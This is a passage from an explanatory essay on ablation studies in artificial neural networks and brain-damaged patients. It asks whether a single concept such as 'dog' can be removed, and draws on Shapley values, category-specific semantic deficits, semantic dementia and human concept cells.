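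An ablation that changes nothing can be equally misleading, because Anna may have a spare patch for dogs, just as she might have spare grandmother cells. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks withstood some damage because different units represented the same features. In language models, later layers sometimes make up for the loss of an earlier one.

### Two units and one task

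Suppose a network's task is to say whether a picture shows a dog. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An experimenter can remove only two of its units, A and B. In one version, either unit is enough for the network to succeed. In another, the network needs both. In a third, the rest of the network can do the task without A and B, but each of them adds an error that only the other cancels.

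| Units left in place | Either is enough | Needs both | Errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an experimenter removes one unit at a time from the network where either is enough, she finds a loss of 0 for A and 0 for B. She might conclude that neither unit has anything to do with dogs, but removing both causes the full loss of 1. In the network where both are needed, she finds a loss of 1 for each unit. The individual losses add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although removing both units causes a loss of 1 in either network.

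The Shapley value divides the credit more sensibly. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a prize among players who had won it together. To calculate it, we start with both units missing, put them back one at a time, and record how much each raises the score. We do this for every possible order and average the results for each unit. If either unit is enough, A raises the score by 1 when it is restored first and by 0 when it is restored second, so its average is 0.5. If the network needs both, A adds 0 when restored first and 1 when restored second, so its average is again 0.5, and B's values are the same as A's in both cases.

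For a network of *n* units, the Shapley value of unit *i* is

*φ*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every group of units that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of units in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those units work. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* arrive before *i*. The values of all the units add up to the difference between the score with every unit and the score with none.

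A Shapley value of 0.5 fairly measures how much credit A deserves, but it is not much help to someone who wants to remove DOG, because they must destroy both units in one network and only one in the other. In the network whose errors cancel, A lowers the score by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, even though removing it would break the network.

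Real networks also have too many units for anyone to try every combination. Twenty units already have 1,048,576 combinations. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes the search for important groups of neurons as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. It lists some shortcuts, such as grouping similar neurons before ablating them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes another, Neuron Shapley, in which Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly.

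Recent work does more to account for the cancelling pair. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into components and defines how important each one is for a particular input, so a component may be important for a picture of a wolf but not for a picture of a spaniel. A component is unimportant to the extent that researchers can ablate it without changing the output, whether they remove it wholly or partly, and whether or not they also remove other unimportant components.

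*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a strict test of this kind. Suppose two components can be removed together without changing the output, but not singly. The strict test counts both as important, whereas a test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant components at once might count both as unimportant. Trying every combination is impractical, so the method tries random partial removals and also searches for the ones that change the output most. An experimenter who claims to have removed DOG cleanly should search for the worst damage to WOLF in the same way.

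### Patients with opposite losses

Neurologists can't remove parts of a patient's brain in every combination, so they compare patients. If Anna fails a test about dogs but passes one about teaspoons, she shows a single dissociation. This may mean only that the dog test is harder, since general damage would probably affect the harder test first. But if Boris passes the dog test and fails the teaspoon test, the dog test can't simply be the harder one. Together, Anna and Boris show a double dissociation.

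*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension, so neurologists infer that the two areas are relatively independent. Many go further and infer that the mind contains a separate module for each ability. Some patients also seem to lose their knowledge of animals but keep their knowledge of tools. *Commentary on Thomas* describes how researchers make the same inference about such categories of material, and warns against applying it uncritically. The experimenter chooses the categories, and the brain may not divide its work in the same way.

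Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in an artificial network that had no such modules. Some people with brain damage read abstract words such as "truth" worse than concrete words such as "table", and others do the reverse. Plaut's network read words using separate layers for spelling, meaning and sound, along with clean-up units that pulled a roughly correct pattern of meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. No part of the network was reserved for either sort of word. It mostly had trouble with abstract words when he damaged the connections leading from spelling towards meaning, and with concrete words when he damaged those from meaning to the clean-up units.

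In defense of the inference, the dissociation did reflect a real division in the network, since these pathways are different parts with different jobs. But a neurologist would have reported a different division, between abstract and concrete words. Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite deficits might have damage to the same pathway.

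*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism, and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions in such a network. On average they harm abstract and concrete words equally, but the gap between the two scores varies from lesion to lesion, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will leave the score for abstract words more than 20 points below the score for concrete words, and about 23 will do the opposite. If the researcher published only the most extreme case in each direction, the pair would look like a double dissociation.

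The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be a general rule for discovering modules, but he still thinks evidence from patients is useful. Even a single dissociation can count against a class of theories if none of them can reproduce it. For example, people with phonological dyslexia read familiar words fairly well but struggle with invented ones, and some network models of reading do not easily reproduce this pattern.

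Whether the brain has modules matters less for removing a concept than for mapping the mind. If Anna has lost DOG and kept TEASPOON, then damage can remove one concept and spare the other, however the brain is organized. If there are no modules, the neurologist would be wrong only in saying that the lost patch was the part for dogs.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the processor failed to draw its first frame.

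| Result of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip contained.)

The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two numbers. The usual reasoning would assign each of the 186 in the second row to a particular game, such as Donkey Kong, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Presumably one game needed an operation to start that the other two did not. The researchers doubt that the result would hold for other games. A fourth game might well need some of the same 186 transistors, and a neurologist who tests Anna on dogs, teaspoons and hammers also has only three probes.

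Recording the chip's activity was no better a guide to how it worked. A few transistors switched in close step with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as a neuron's firing may follow the brightness of a light. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed had no direct connection with brightness. They suggest that these transistors were probably responding to differences between stages of the game.

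A processor is a poor model of a brain in some ways, as they admit. It has far less redundancy, and it can't reorganise itself after an injury. But these differences would mostly make a brain harder to interpret, since a backup or a recovery can hide what the lost part did. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. For Anna, the equivalent would be a test that uses only DOG. No such test exists, because even picking a dog out of four photographs involves seeing, attending, remembering the instructions and pointing.

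### Cat neurons

Some units in image-recognition networks respond strongly to one class of picture and hardly at all to others. Researchers can silence such a unit without touching its neighbours, then test whether the network still recognises that class. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether highly selective units matter more than the rest. To measure a unit's selectivity, they took its average activity for its favourite class, subtracted its average for all the other classes, and divided the result by the sum of the two averages. If a unit averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is 8/10, or 0.8.

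The researchers then silenced units one at a time. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage caused by silencing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. (A correlation of 1 would mean that silencing the more selective of any two units always did more damage.) In networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of units in the early layers. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) reports that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons whose activity made no obvious sense.

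How a network learned also affects how much accuracy it loses when units are deleted. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. As the researchers deleted more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. The researchers suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network is using.

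*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) replied that average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. One network in the study sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 of a point. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also harmed the network's recognition of fountains and hot springs.

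Chance alone would produce a bad result somewhere among 365 classes, but it would not explain why the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos's finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the loss of overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to the largest loss in any single class. The two results are compatible, and Zhou's is more useful for removing concepts, because a clean removal of DOG ought to leave average accuracy nearly unchanged.

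Even so, the network could still recognise bedrooms without the bed unit, and presumably recognised most of them as before. To lower accuracy on one class further, Zhou and colleagues kept removing whichever unit would reduce it most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random had a negligible effect.

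Removing a unit may also impair abilities that do not fit any single concept. In a network that recognised objects, one unit responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it mainly impaired the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. It would be hard to guess from those losses alone that the unit detected trade signs.

### What goes in place of the missing activity

To silence a unit in an artificial network, an experimenter has to replace its activity with some number. Zero is the obvious choice, but the unit may never take that value in normal use.

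Suppose a unit's activity is 6 for pictures of dogs and 4 for all other pictures, and half the pictures show dogs. A later stage subtracts 5 from this activity and adds the result to the evidence from other units. If the total is above zero, the network reports a dog. For one picture of a spaniel, the other evidence comes to 3.

| Activity that the later stage receives | Unit's contribution | Total | Report |
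|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (unit intact) | +1 | 4 | Dog |
| 0 (zero) | −5 | −2 | Not a dog |
| 5 (the unit's average) | 0 | 3 | Dog |
| 4 (from a picture of a cat) | −1 | 2 | Dog |

The unit looks indispensable when the replacement is zero, but with either of the other replacements the network still recognises the spaniel. The zero not only removed evidence for a dog but also acted as much stronger evidence against one than any real picture could provide. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that zeros often give noisy results for this sort of reason.

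Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activity with its average can do more damage than replacing it with zero. Their units output zero whenever their combined input was negative, so zero was probably a common value for them, while the average may have been rare.

A value taken from another input is one that the unit really produces. *The Hydra Effect* took its replacements from 15 other prompts, the texts that researchers give a language model to continue. But the result depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. In the example, a value from a picture of another dog would also be 6, so nothing would change. Using a value from a picture of a cat tests whether the network needs the unit to tell this dog from a cat, and using one from a picture of a wolf tests the same for a wolf.

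Jonas and Kording made a choice of this kind when they forced each transistor on, and forcing each one off might have given different counts. A neurologist studying a stroke has no such choice, because dead cells send no signals. Their permanent silence may be as abnormal for the cells that used to receive those signals as a zero was for the later stage in the table. Abnormal input to the remaining parts might also be why Gregory's radio howls.

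### Every mask at once

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to study many combinations of removals together. It describes each combination by a mask, a list with a 1 for every unit that stays and a 0 for every unit set to zero. While most ablation studies estimate how likely a network is to succeed with a given mask, Nam and colleagues estimate how likely each mask is, given that the network succeeded.

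In the simplest version, every mask is equally likely beforehand. In the two-unit network where either unit is enough, three of the four masks succeed and A is present in two of them, so the probability that A was present is 2/3. Where both units are necessary, only one mask succeeds and the probability is 1. Where the errors cancel, the masks that keep both units or remove both succeed, so the probability is 1/2, the same as for a unit that makes no difference. But the full distribution shows that A and B are always present together or absent together in the masks that succeed, which neither single removals nor the Shapley value would reveal.

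Nam and colleagues tried this on a small network that had learned, from people's ratings, which of 2,896 features belong to each of 350 animals. The features were divided into 36 classes, and each task was to give an animal's features from one class, such as the categories an elephant belongs to. The researchers masked units in the 24-unit layer that represented the task, which allows about 16.8 million different masks. They weighted each mask by its odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a mask with 95 per cent accuracy counted 19 times as much as one with 50 per cent.

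A unit's activity was only an imperfect guide to its importance (the correlation was 0.661), and many very active units were unimportant. Knowing whether one particular unit was present typically removed only about 4 per cent of the uncertainty about which task the network had done, while knowing the whole mask removed 82.6 per cent. Nam and colleagues conclude that the network represented its tasks by groups of units, and that each unit served several tasks.

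They also measured how much the importance of one unit depended on which others were present. For the two units whose errors cancel, this measure would be 50 per cent. In the trained network it averaged 4.62 per cent, so removing units one at a time would have been less misleading there than the two-unit examples suggest. This was one simple network, though. Each additional unit doubles the number of masks, so the researchers expect larger models to need approximations. They masked the units for tasks, not the ones for animals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could lose the concept of a dog and keep the concept of a wolf.

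### Evidence that a patch represents dogs

To show that a patch of Anna's cortex represents dogs, a researcher would want several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Cells in the patch should respond when she sees a dog, hears one bark or reads the word "dog", and they should respond much less to wolves and foxes. By itself, this evidence would be no better than the evidence that some transistors represented brightness.

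Silencing the cells should then impair her thinking about dogs and leave her thinking about wolves nearly intact. It would help to silence them briefly and in more than one way, because a loss that appears with only one method may come from that method. Cells that only keep other cells running could still pass this test if thinking about dogs happened to depend on them most.

Stimulation is good at exposing cells that a concept needs but that don't store it. If the cells do store Anna's concept of a dog, activating them while she looks at a blank wall should make her think of a dog, and not just of an animal or a flash of light. If they only support the concept, activating them shouldn't bring a dog to mind, just as extra power from a phone's battery won't bring up a particular address. But stimulated cells also excite others, so even if Anna does think of a dog, the thought may depend on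 cells somewhere else.

For this reason, the researcher also needs to trace how later stages use the activity. When Anna sees the spaniel by the door and reaches for the lead, the cells that guide her choice should depend on what the patch sends them. Ideally, the researcher would replace the pattern for a dog with the pattern for a cat and see Anna reach for the cat food. There is already some evidence of this kind for the unit that responded to beds, since removing it made the network worse at recognizing places where beds matter. An experimenter could add to this evidence by switching the unit on for a picture of an empty room and checking whether the network classifies the room as a bedroom.

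A patch could pass all these tests and still represent something slightly different from dogs. If every dog in the experiment was somebody's pet, the patch might represent pets instead. To tell which, the researcher would have to test Anna with a pet goldfish and a stray dog.

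## Whether brain damage ever removes a single concept

The narrowest losses of knowledge that neurologists have documented well are of whole categories, such as animals, or fruit and vegetables. Someone who has lost most of what he knew about animals has lost far more than the concept DOG. But such patients are the closest medical cases to people hit by the gun, and their losses give some idea of which parts of knowledge can be lost without the rest when the damage is untargeted.

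### Wasps and wheelbarrows

Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, studied four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. All four had severe amnesia. Two could still speak fluently: J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student, and S.B.Y., a 48-year-old naval officer. The researchers showed them 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 of objects, and asked them to name or describe each one. They then read the names aloud and asked for definitions. Three judges marked the answers leniently, but gave no credit for naming only a general category ("an animal") or for describing a feature visible in the picture, such as a tail.

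| Patient and test | Living things correct | Objects correct |
|---|---|---|
| J.B.R., pictures | 6% | 90% |
| J.B.R., spoken words | 8% | 79% |
| S.B.Y., pictures | 0% | 75% |
| S.B.Y., spoken words | 0% | 52% |

J.B.R. defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but all he could say about a daffodil was that it was a plant. S.B.Y. knew what a wheelbarrow was for and thought a wasp was a "bird that flies". Their knowledge of broad categories was much better preserved. J.B.R. gave the right broad category for 90 per cent of the living things in this test, but on another list he scored only 50 per cent on his first attempt and 63 per cent on his second.

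The other two patients, K.B. and I.N.G., could not speak well enough to define anything, so the researchers asked them to match a spoken word to one of five pictures. K.B. picked the right animal 45 per cent of the time and the right object 85 per cent of the time. I.N.G. scored 80 per cent for animals and 97 per cent for objects. Guessing would have given 20 per cent. Trouble finding words can't explain these scores, because the patients only had to choose a picture.

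"Living things" only roughly describes what J.B.R. had lost. He also tried to define 12 words from each of 26 categories. He could not define any of the flowers, fruits, trees or vegetables, while a healthy person of the same age and occupation defined between 7 and 11 of each. But he defined 6 of the 12 animals and 10 of the 12 body parts, which also belong to living things. He did badly with some nonliving things too, defining only 2 of the 12 musical instruments and doing very badly with cloth and precious stones.

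### Whether animals are just harder

Mild general damage could look like a loss of animals, because a zebra is less familiar to most people than a spoon and a drawing of it has more detail. Warrington and Shallice balanced their words for frequency as far as they could. They also tested S.B.Y. on 100 drawings rated for familiarity. He identified 60 per cent of the objects, 25 per cent of the foods and 13 per cent of the animals, and the advantage for objects remained after the researchers allowed for familiarity. Foods are a useful check because healthy people rated them as especially familiar, yet J.B.R. identified 20 per cent of pictured foods and 87 per cent of pictured objects.

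Warrington and Shallice did not report a control for the visual complexity of the pictures. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, describe a study by Farah, McMullen and Meyer that included one. After the researchers allowed for complexity, familiarity, name frequency and resemblance to other things, whether a thing was living still helped to predict whether two people with head injuries would recognise it. In groups of people with Alzheimer's disease, though, Tippett, Grossman and Farah (1996) found that the category difference depended on whether testers had matched the items for such factors. Some reported deficits are probably products of the test, but J.B.R.'s gap of 84 points would be hard to explain this way.

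A few patients show the reverse pattern. Farah and McClelland report two people, V.E.R. and Y.O.T., who matched 86 per cent of animal names to the right picture but only 63 and 67 per cent of object names. So animals can't be the harder category for everyone.

### Evolved categories or kinds of feature

To tell a lion from a leopard, a person has to know what each looks like. Jars, jugs and vases come in many shapes, and people tell them apart by what they keep in them. Warrington and Shallice therefore suggested that the brain stores sensory and functional features separately, and that their patients had lost mostly sensory features. This would explain why J.B.R. failed with cloth and precious stones, which people also tell apart by look and feel. It doesn't obviously explain the results for body parts or musical instruments, which the researchers listed as anomalies.

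Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, argue that evolution produced separate brain systems for knowledge of animate and inanimate things, so an injury can damage one and spare the other. Their patient, E.W., had disproportionate trouble with animals and was severely impaired at recognising them by both sight and sound.

Deficits confined to one kind of living thing favour opponents of the sensory account. *Neural subsystems for object knowledge* describes a patient, K.R., who could not name animals whether she saw or heard them, but had no difficulty naming other living things or objects. She also did strikingly badly when asked to describe animals, for instance to say what colour an elephant is. M.D., the patient in Hart, Berndt and Caramazza's *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction*, had trouble naming fruit and vegetables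 but not animals. It is hard to see how brain damage could produce both patterns if a single store of visual features served all living things. A defender of the sensory account could divide the store further, perhaps because colour matters more for fruit and shape for animals.

A 2003 review of 79 case studies by Capitani and colleagues also challenges the view that patients who lose their knowledge of animals have really lost knowledge of visual features. *Grandmother cells* reports that the reviewers found no link between the category a patient had lost and the kind of knowledge that was missing. If the view were right, patients who had lost animals should know what animals do much better than what they look like.

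The evolved-systems view gives only limited support to the idea that the gun could work. Evolution may have given people a system for animals, but presumably not one for spaniels, and the view leaves open whether anyone could separate DOG from WOLF within the animal system.

### Sixty visual units

Farah and McClelland built an artificial network to find out whether damage to visual features alone could produce a deficit for living things. To decide how many visual and functional features to give it, they had 42 students read dictionary definitions. Half the students underlined descriptions of what a thing looks like, and the other half underlined descriptions of what it does or is for. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but by only 1.4 to 1 for objects.

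The network therefore had 60 visual units and 20 functional ones, along with separate units for names and pictures. It learned ten living things and ten non-living ones, each represented by a random pattern. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional units, while a non-living thing used 9.4 visual units and 6.7 functional units. After training, the network could produce the name from the picture and the picture from the name. The researchers then destroyed units at random and counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19.

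| Damage | Living things correct | Non-living things correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of visual units | 86% | 91% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

Guessing among 20 patterns would give 5 per cent correct. Although the network had no part dedicated to living things, it lost almost all its knowledge of them and kept most of the rest. Four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units, behaved in much the same way.

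The model also partly explains why patients forget what animals do. One man studied by Silveri and Gainotti could identify only 58 per cent of animals from clues that did not mention their appearance, such as "king of the jungle" for a lion. In the network, units keep one another at the right level of activity. When a living thing loses most of its visual units, its two or so functional units get too little support from the others, so the functional knowledge fails too, even though it was not damaged directly. The explanation is incomplete because the network still lost more visual than functional knowledge of living things, and Capitani's review did not find that difference across patients.

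The figures also allow a rough estimate for a lesion that Farah and McClelland did not make. Suppose an experimenter destroyed only the 16 visual units that represented one living thing, say the dog. The dog would lose all of its visual units, which make up about 27 per cent of the visual units in the network. If the units were assigned at random, each of the other nine living things would lose about 27 per cent of its visual units too. The network still got 98 per cent of living things right after 20 per cent damage and 86 per cent after 40 per cent, so it would still get most of the other nine right.

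A network that loses whole categories under random damage might lose a single concept fairly cleanly if the damage were targeted, but viral damage isn't targeted in this way. The estimate is generous in one respect, because random patterns make DOG no more similar to WOLF than to DAFFODIL. In a brain, WOLF would probably share more of DOG's cells and so be damaged more when DOG was removed.

### From zebra to horse to animal

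People with semantic dementia slowly lose their knowledge as the front and lower side parts of both temporal lobes shrink. They may call a zebra a horse, and they usually lose knowledge of animals and objects alike. They still speak grammatically, see normally, and know where they are and what day it is.

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, analysed 57 sessions in which 15 of these patients tried to name 48 drawings. The worse a patient's naming, the more often they gave no name, and the more often they gave one that was correct but too general, such as "animal" for a dog. Wrong names from the same broad domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, became more common at first and then less so. At every stage, patients hardly ever gave an animal's name to an object, or the reverse.

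The researchers explain this pattern with a network that has one layer for what things look like, one for names and verbal descriptions, and a third layer between them. Activity must pass through the middle layer to get from a picture to a name. The units in this layer have no assigned meanings. During training they come to respond similarly to things that look alike and have similar descriptions, so the pattern of activity for a zebra ends up close to the one for a horse and far from the one for a train. Psychologists now call this general arrangement hub-and-spoke. The spokes are brain regions for sight, sound, speech, action and so on, and the hub that connects them is in the front of the temporal lobes, the area that semantic dementia damages.

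A much simplified hub, whose state is a single number, shows why damage removes specific names first. In this example, the state is 10 for zebras, 11 for horses and 40 for trains. The network has been trained to produce "zebra" only between 9.5 and 10.5, but "animal" anywhere between 0 and 20. If damage shifts the state for a zebra by 0.7, the network can no longer produce "zebra", and at 10.7 it may well produce "horse". A shift of 5 moves the state outside the range for either name but leaves it well within the range for "animal". Only a very large shift would make the network produce "train" for a zebra.

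In the full network, feedback makes the slide from zebra to horse more likely. When the network is healthy, the zebra pattern in the hub activates the feature "has stripes", which helps to hold the hub at that pattern. If damage moves the hub slightly away from the zebra pattern, "has stripes" may not activate. The remaining features, which zebras share with horses, then pull the hub towards the horse pattern. After more damage, the patterns for all the animals merge, and the network can produce only the features that most animals share.

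This account predicts graded loss because every item depends on the same connections. Rogers and colleagues simulated the illness by cutting connections at random, from 10 per cent for the mildest quarter of the sessions to 35 per cent for the worst. Each cut slightly shifts the patterns for many things, and concepts with close neighbours fail first. No small group of connections serves ZEBRA alone, so a small injury cannot remove only that concept. A calculated change to many connections at once might still remove it alone, as such a change did for an item in the memory with four weights.

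Damage to a hub that serves every category should affect both fruit and furniture, so it doesn't by itself explain why J.B.R. lost knowledge of fruit but kept knowledge of furniture. The virus may also have destroyed visual features of the kind in Farah and McClelland's network. *Category-Specific Semantic Deficits in Focal and Widespread Brain Damage* uses a different network to explore another possibility, that categories differ in how strongly their features correlate. Something with fur usually also has legs and eyes, and such clusters may respond to damage differently from features that occur more independently. That network also produced category deficits without having a separate place for any category.

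### The patient nobody has reported

*Grandmother cells* found no report of anyone losing recognition of just one highly familiar thing. Its evidence includes the 79 cases in Capitani's review, in which 61 patients were worse with biological categories, 18 were worse with artefacts, and none had lost just one item. The paper accepts that narrowly tuned cells exist but argues that they do little or nothing for recognition. If recognising Grandmother by sight depended entirely on a small group of cells, some patient should have lost those cells and no others.

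*Grandmother cells* responds to the objection that strokes and infections damage too large an area to remove a single concept. It argues that the damage in Alzheimer's disease starts small, so some patients should lose the concept of one person or one kind of object early on. It adds that cells with similar preferences tend to lie together in columns, so one small injury could destroy all the grandmother cells for a concept.

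Neither answer is very strong. *Category-Specific Semantic Deficits in Focal and Widespread Brain Damage* describes the damage in Alzheimer's disease as widespread and patchy, which is very different from a single small lesion. And if cells for similar things lie together, the cells for Grandmother are probably next to those for Grandfather and Aunt Sally, so an injury big enough to destroy the first group would often destroy the others too. We would then expect broad losses even if every concept had its own cells.

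*Grandmother cells* bases a second argument on recordings of 219 neurons in monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and other things. A computer program used the recordings to identify which category of picture a monkey had seen, with 83 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when the researchers left out the neurons that responded to only one category. This shows that the other neurons carried enough information for the program. The monkeys' brains might still have relied on the selective neurons, and finding out would require silencing them.

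Clinics would also probably miss a patient who had lost one concept. Suppose Anna has 10,000 concepts of drawable things, and a tiny stroke removes one at random. A test with 48 drawings has about one chance in 200 of including it. If it does, she scores 47 out of 48, and the tester attributes the mistake to tiredness. She is unlikely to be tested in the first place, since few people would see a doctor about losing a single concept such as "hedgehog".

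This excuse is weaker for grandmothers, because a family would notice if someone no longer knew her own grandmother but recognised everyone else. The Capgras delusion can be limited to one person, as when a patient insists that her husband has been replaced by an impostor. But she usually agrees that the impostor looks just like him, and she has to be able to think about her husband to believe that this man isn't him. Portnoy could not think about his mother after his operation, so he could not have had such a delusion about her.

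J.B.R. came closer to losing individual concepts than his category scores suggest. Warrington and Shallice showed him 40 line drawings, mostly of objects, twice in one day. He identified 68 per cent each time, and largely the same ones. This suggests that particular items were consistently missing from categories he had mostly kept. But whether he could identify a drawing did little to predict whether he could define its name. Warrington and Shallice concluded that he had separate visual and verbal stores, both damaged. If they are right, a pluralist could say that J.B.R. had lost one of his concepts of a thing and kept another. Even so, he had many small losses in a badly injured brain, so his case does not show the clean removal of a single concept.

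The absence of reported cases therefore counts against the idea that access to a concept depends solely on a few cells packed together and separate from the cells for everything else. It provides little evidence for or against arrangements in which the cells are scattered, have backups or sit among the cells for similar things.

### What becomes of HORSE

If a patient calls zebras horses, atomists have to say whether his concept HORSE still means horse. When he was well, he might have mistaken a zebra for a horse at dusk, as the fox fooled the driver, but better light would have corrected him. Now he calls zebras horses in any light. Zebras activate the symbol as reliably as horses do, through the legs, mane and general shape they share, and neither the law linking horses to the symbol nor the one linking zebras to it seems to depend on the other. On Fodor's theory, the symbol may now mean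 "horse or zebra". An atomist who thinks history fixes content can say instead that HORSE means what it always did and that the patient keeps making mistakes. The first answer allows the loss of ZEBRA to be tied to a change in HORSE, which sounds much more like holism.

Graded holists expect damage to one concept to affect its close neighbours more than distant concepts, and this is roughly what happens in semantic dementia. But this only weakly supports their view, because the same shrinking tissue served both ZEBRA and HORSE. The illness may have damaged each concept directly, rather than changing HORSE by removing ZEBRA. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to remove ZEBRA without touching anything that HORSE uses, which no illness does.

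The case of J.B.R. is harder for strict holists to explain. He lost every flower, fruit, tree and vegetable on the list, but could still say that a compass is for "telling direction you are going". A strict holist must maintain that J.B.R.'s concept COMPASS changed, and can do so because strict holism doesn't imply that the change would be visible in a definition.

Some molecularists would say that DUCK depends on ANIMAL but ANIMAL does not depend on DUCK. They should expect patients to lose the specific concept first, as most do. *Naming a giraffe but not an animal*, by Forde and Humphreys, describes a patient with impaired knowledge who could name things at the level of "giraffe" but not "animal". If this patient had lost ANIMAL and kept GIRAFFE, these molecularists would be wrong that GIRAFFE depends on ANIMAL. But the patient may have lost only the use of the general word. Someone who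 still groups giraffes with dogs rather than lamp-posts, and expects them to need feeding, has probably kept ANIMAL.

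## Concept cells in humans and memory erasure in animals

Illness destroys whole patches of tissue, so it can't show what would happen if someone destroyed only the cells that respond to one thing. In people, researchers have recorded from cells that respond to one person or place and to little else, but they have not destroyed them. In mice, they have killed chosen cells and spared their neighbours, and the mice lost a particular fear.

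### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Surgeons can sometimes cure epilepsy by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If they can't tell where that is, they may put electrodes into the patient's brain and wait a week or two for enough seizures. Meanwhile, researchers can record from single neurons as the patient looks at pictures. Quian Quiroga, Fried, Koch and their colleagues have published such recordings since 2005, taken from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex around them.

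In a typical session, researchers record from up to a hundred cells and show about a hundred pictures. A cell counts as responding if it fires well above its usual rate soon after a picture appears. About 15 of the hundred cells respond to at least one picture. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal cell that fired only once every two seconds on average. Of all its spikes in the session, 45 per cent came in response to a picture of Stonehenge.

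The most famous of these cells fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 other pictures. A cell might do this by detecting a hairstyle, so the researchers also tested some cells with names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their report of a cell that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. Another responded to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. The researchers could work out from the firing of such cells which person the patient was looking at, but generally not which photograph.

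The cells' nicknames are only approximate. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston cell did not respond when she stood next to her former husband, Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The Winfrey cell also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda, and a cell in one patient responded to Quian Quiroga and three other researchers who had worked with that patient.

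These cells can fire even when their preferred concept is not on the screen. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 of them in twelve patients who had to compare pictures. When patients had to compare a different picture with a cell's preferred concept, 33 of the cells also fired for that picture, after a delay. They did not when the task required no such comparison. We would expect this of cells that take part in thinking about a concept, but it doesn't show that the thinking depends on them.

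### Millions of cells, dozens of concepts

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many cells respond to one concept. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that units respond to between 1 and 3 per cent of the pictures on average. If this holds for the 15 per cent of cells that respond to anything, an average picture would activate between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all cells. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so if the recorded cells are typical, between 1.5 and 4.5 million respond to Jennifer Aniston.

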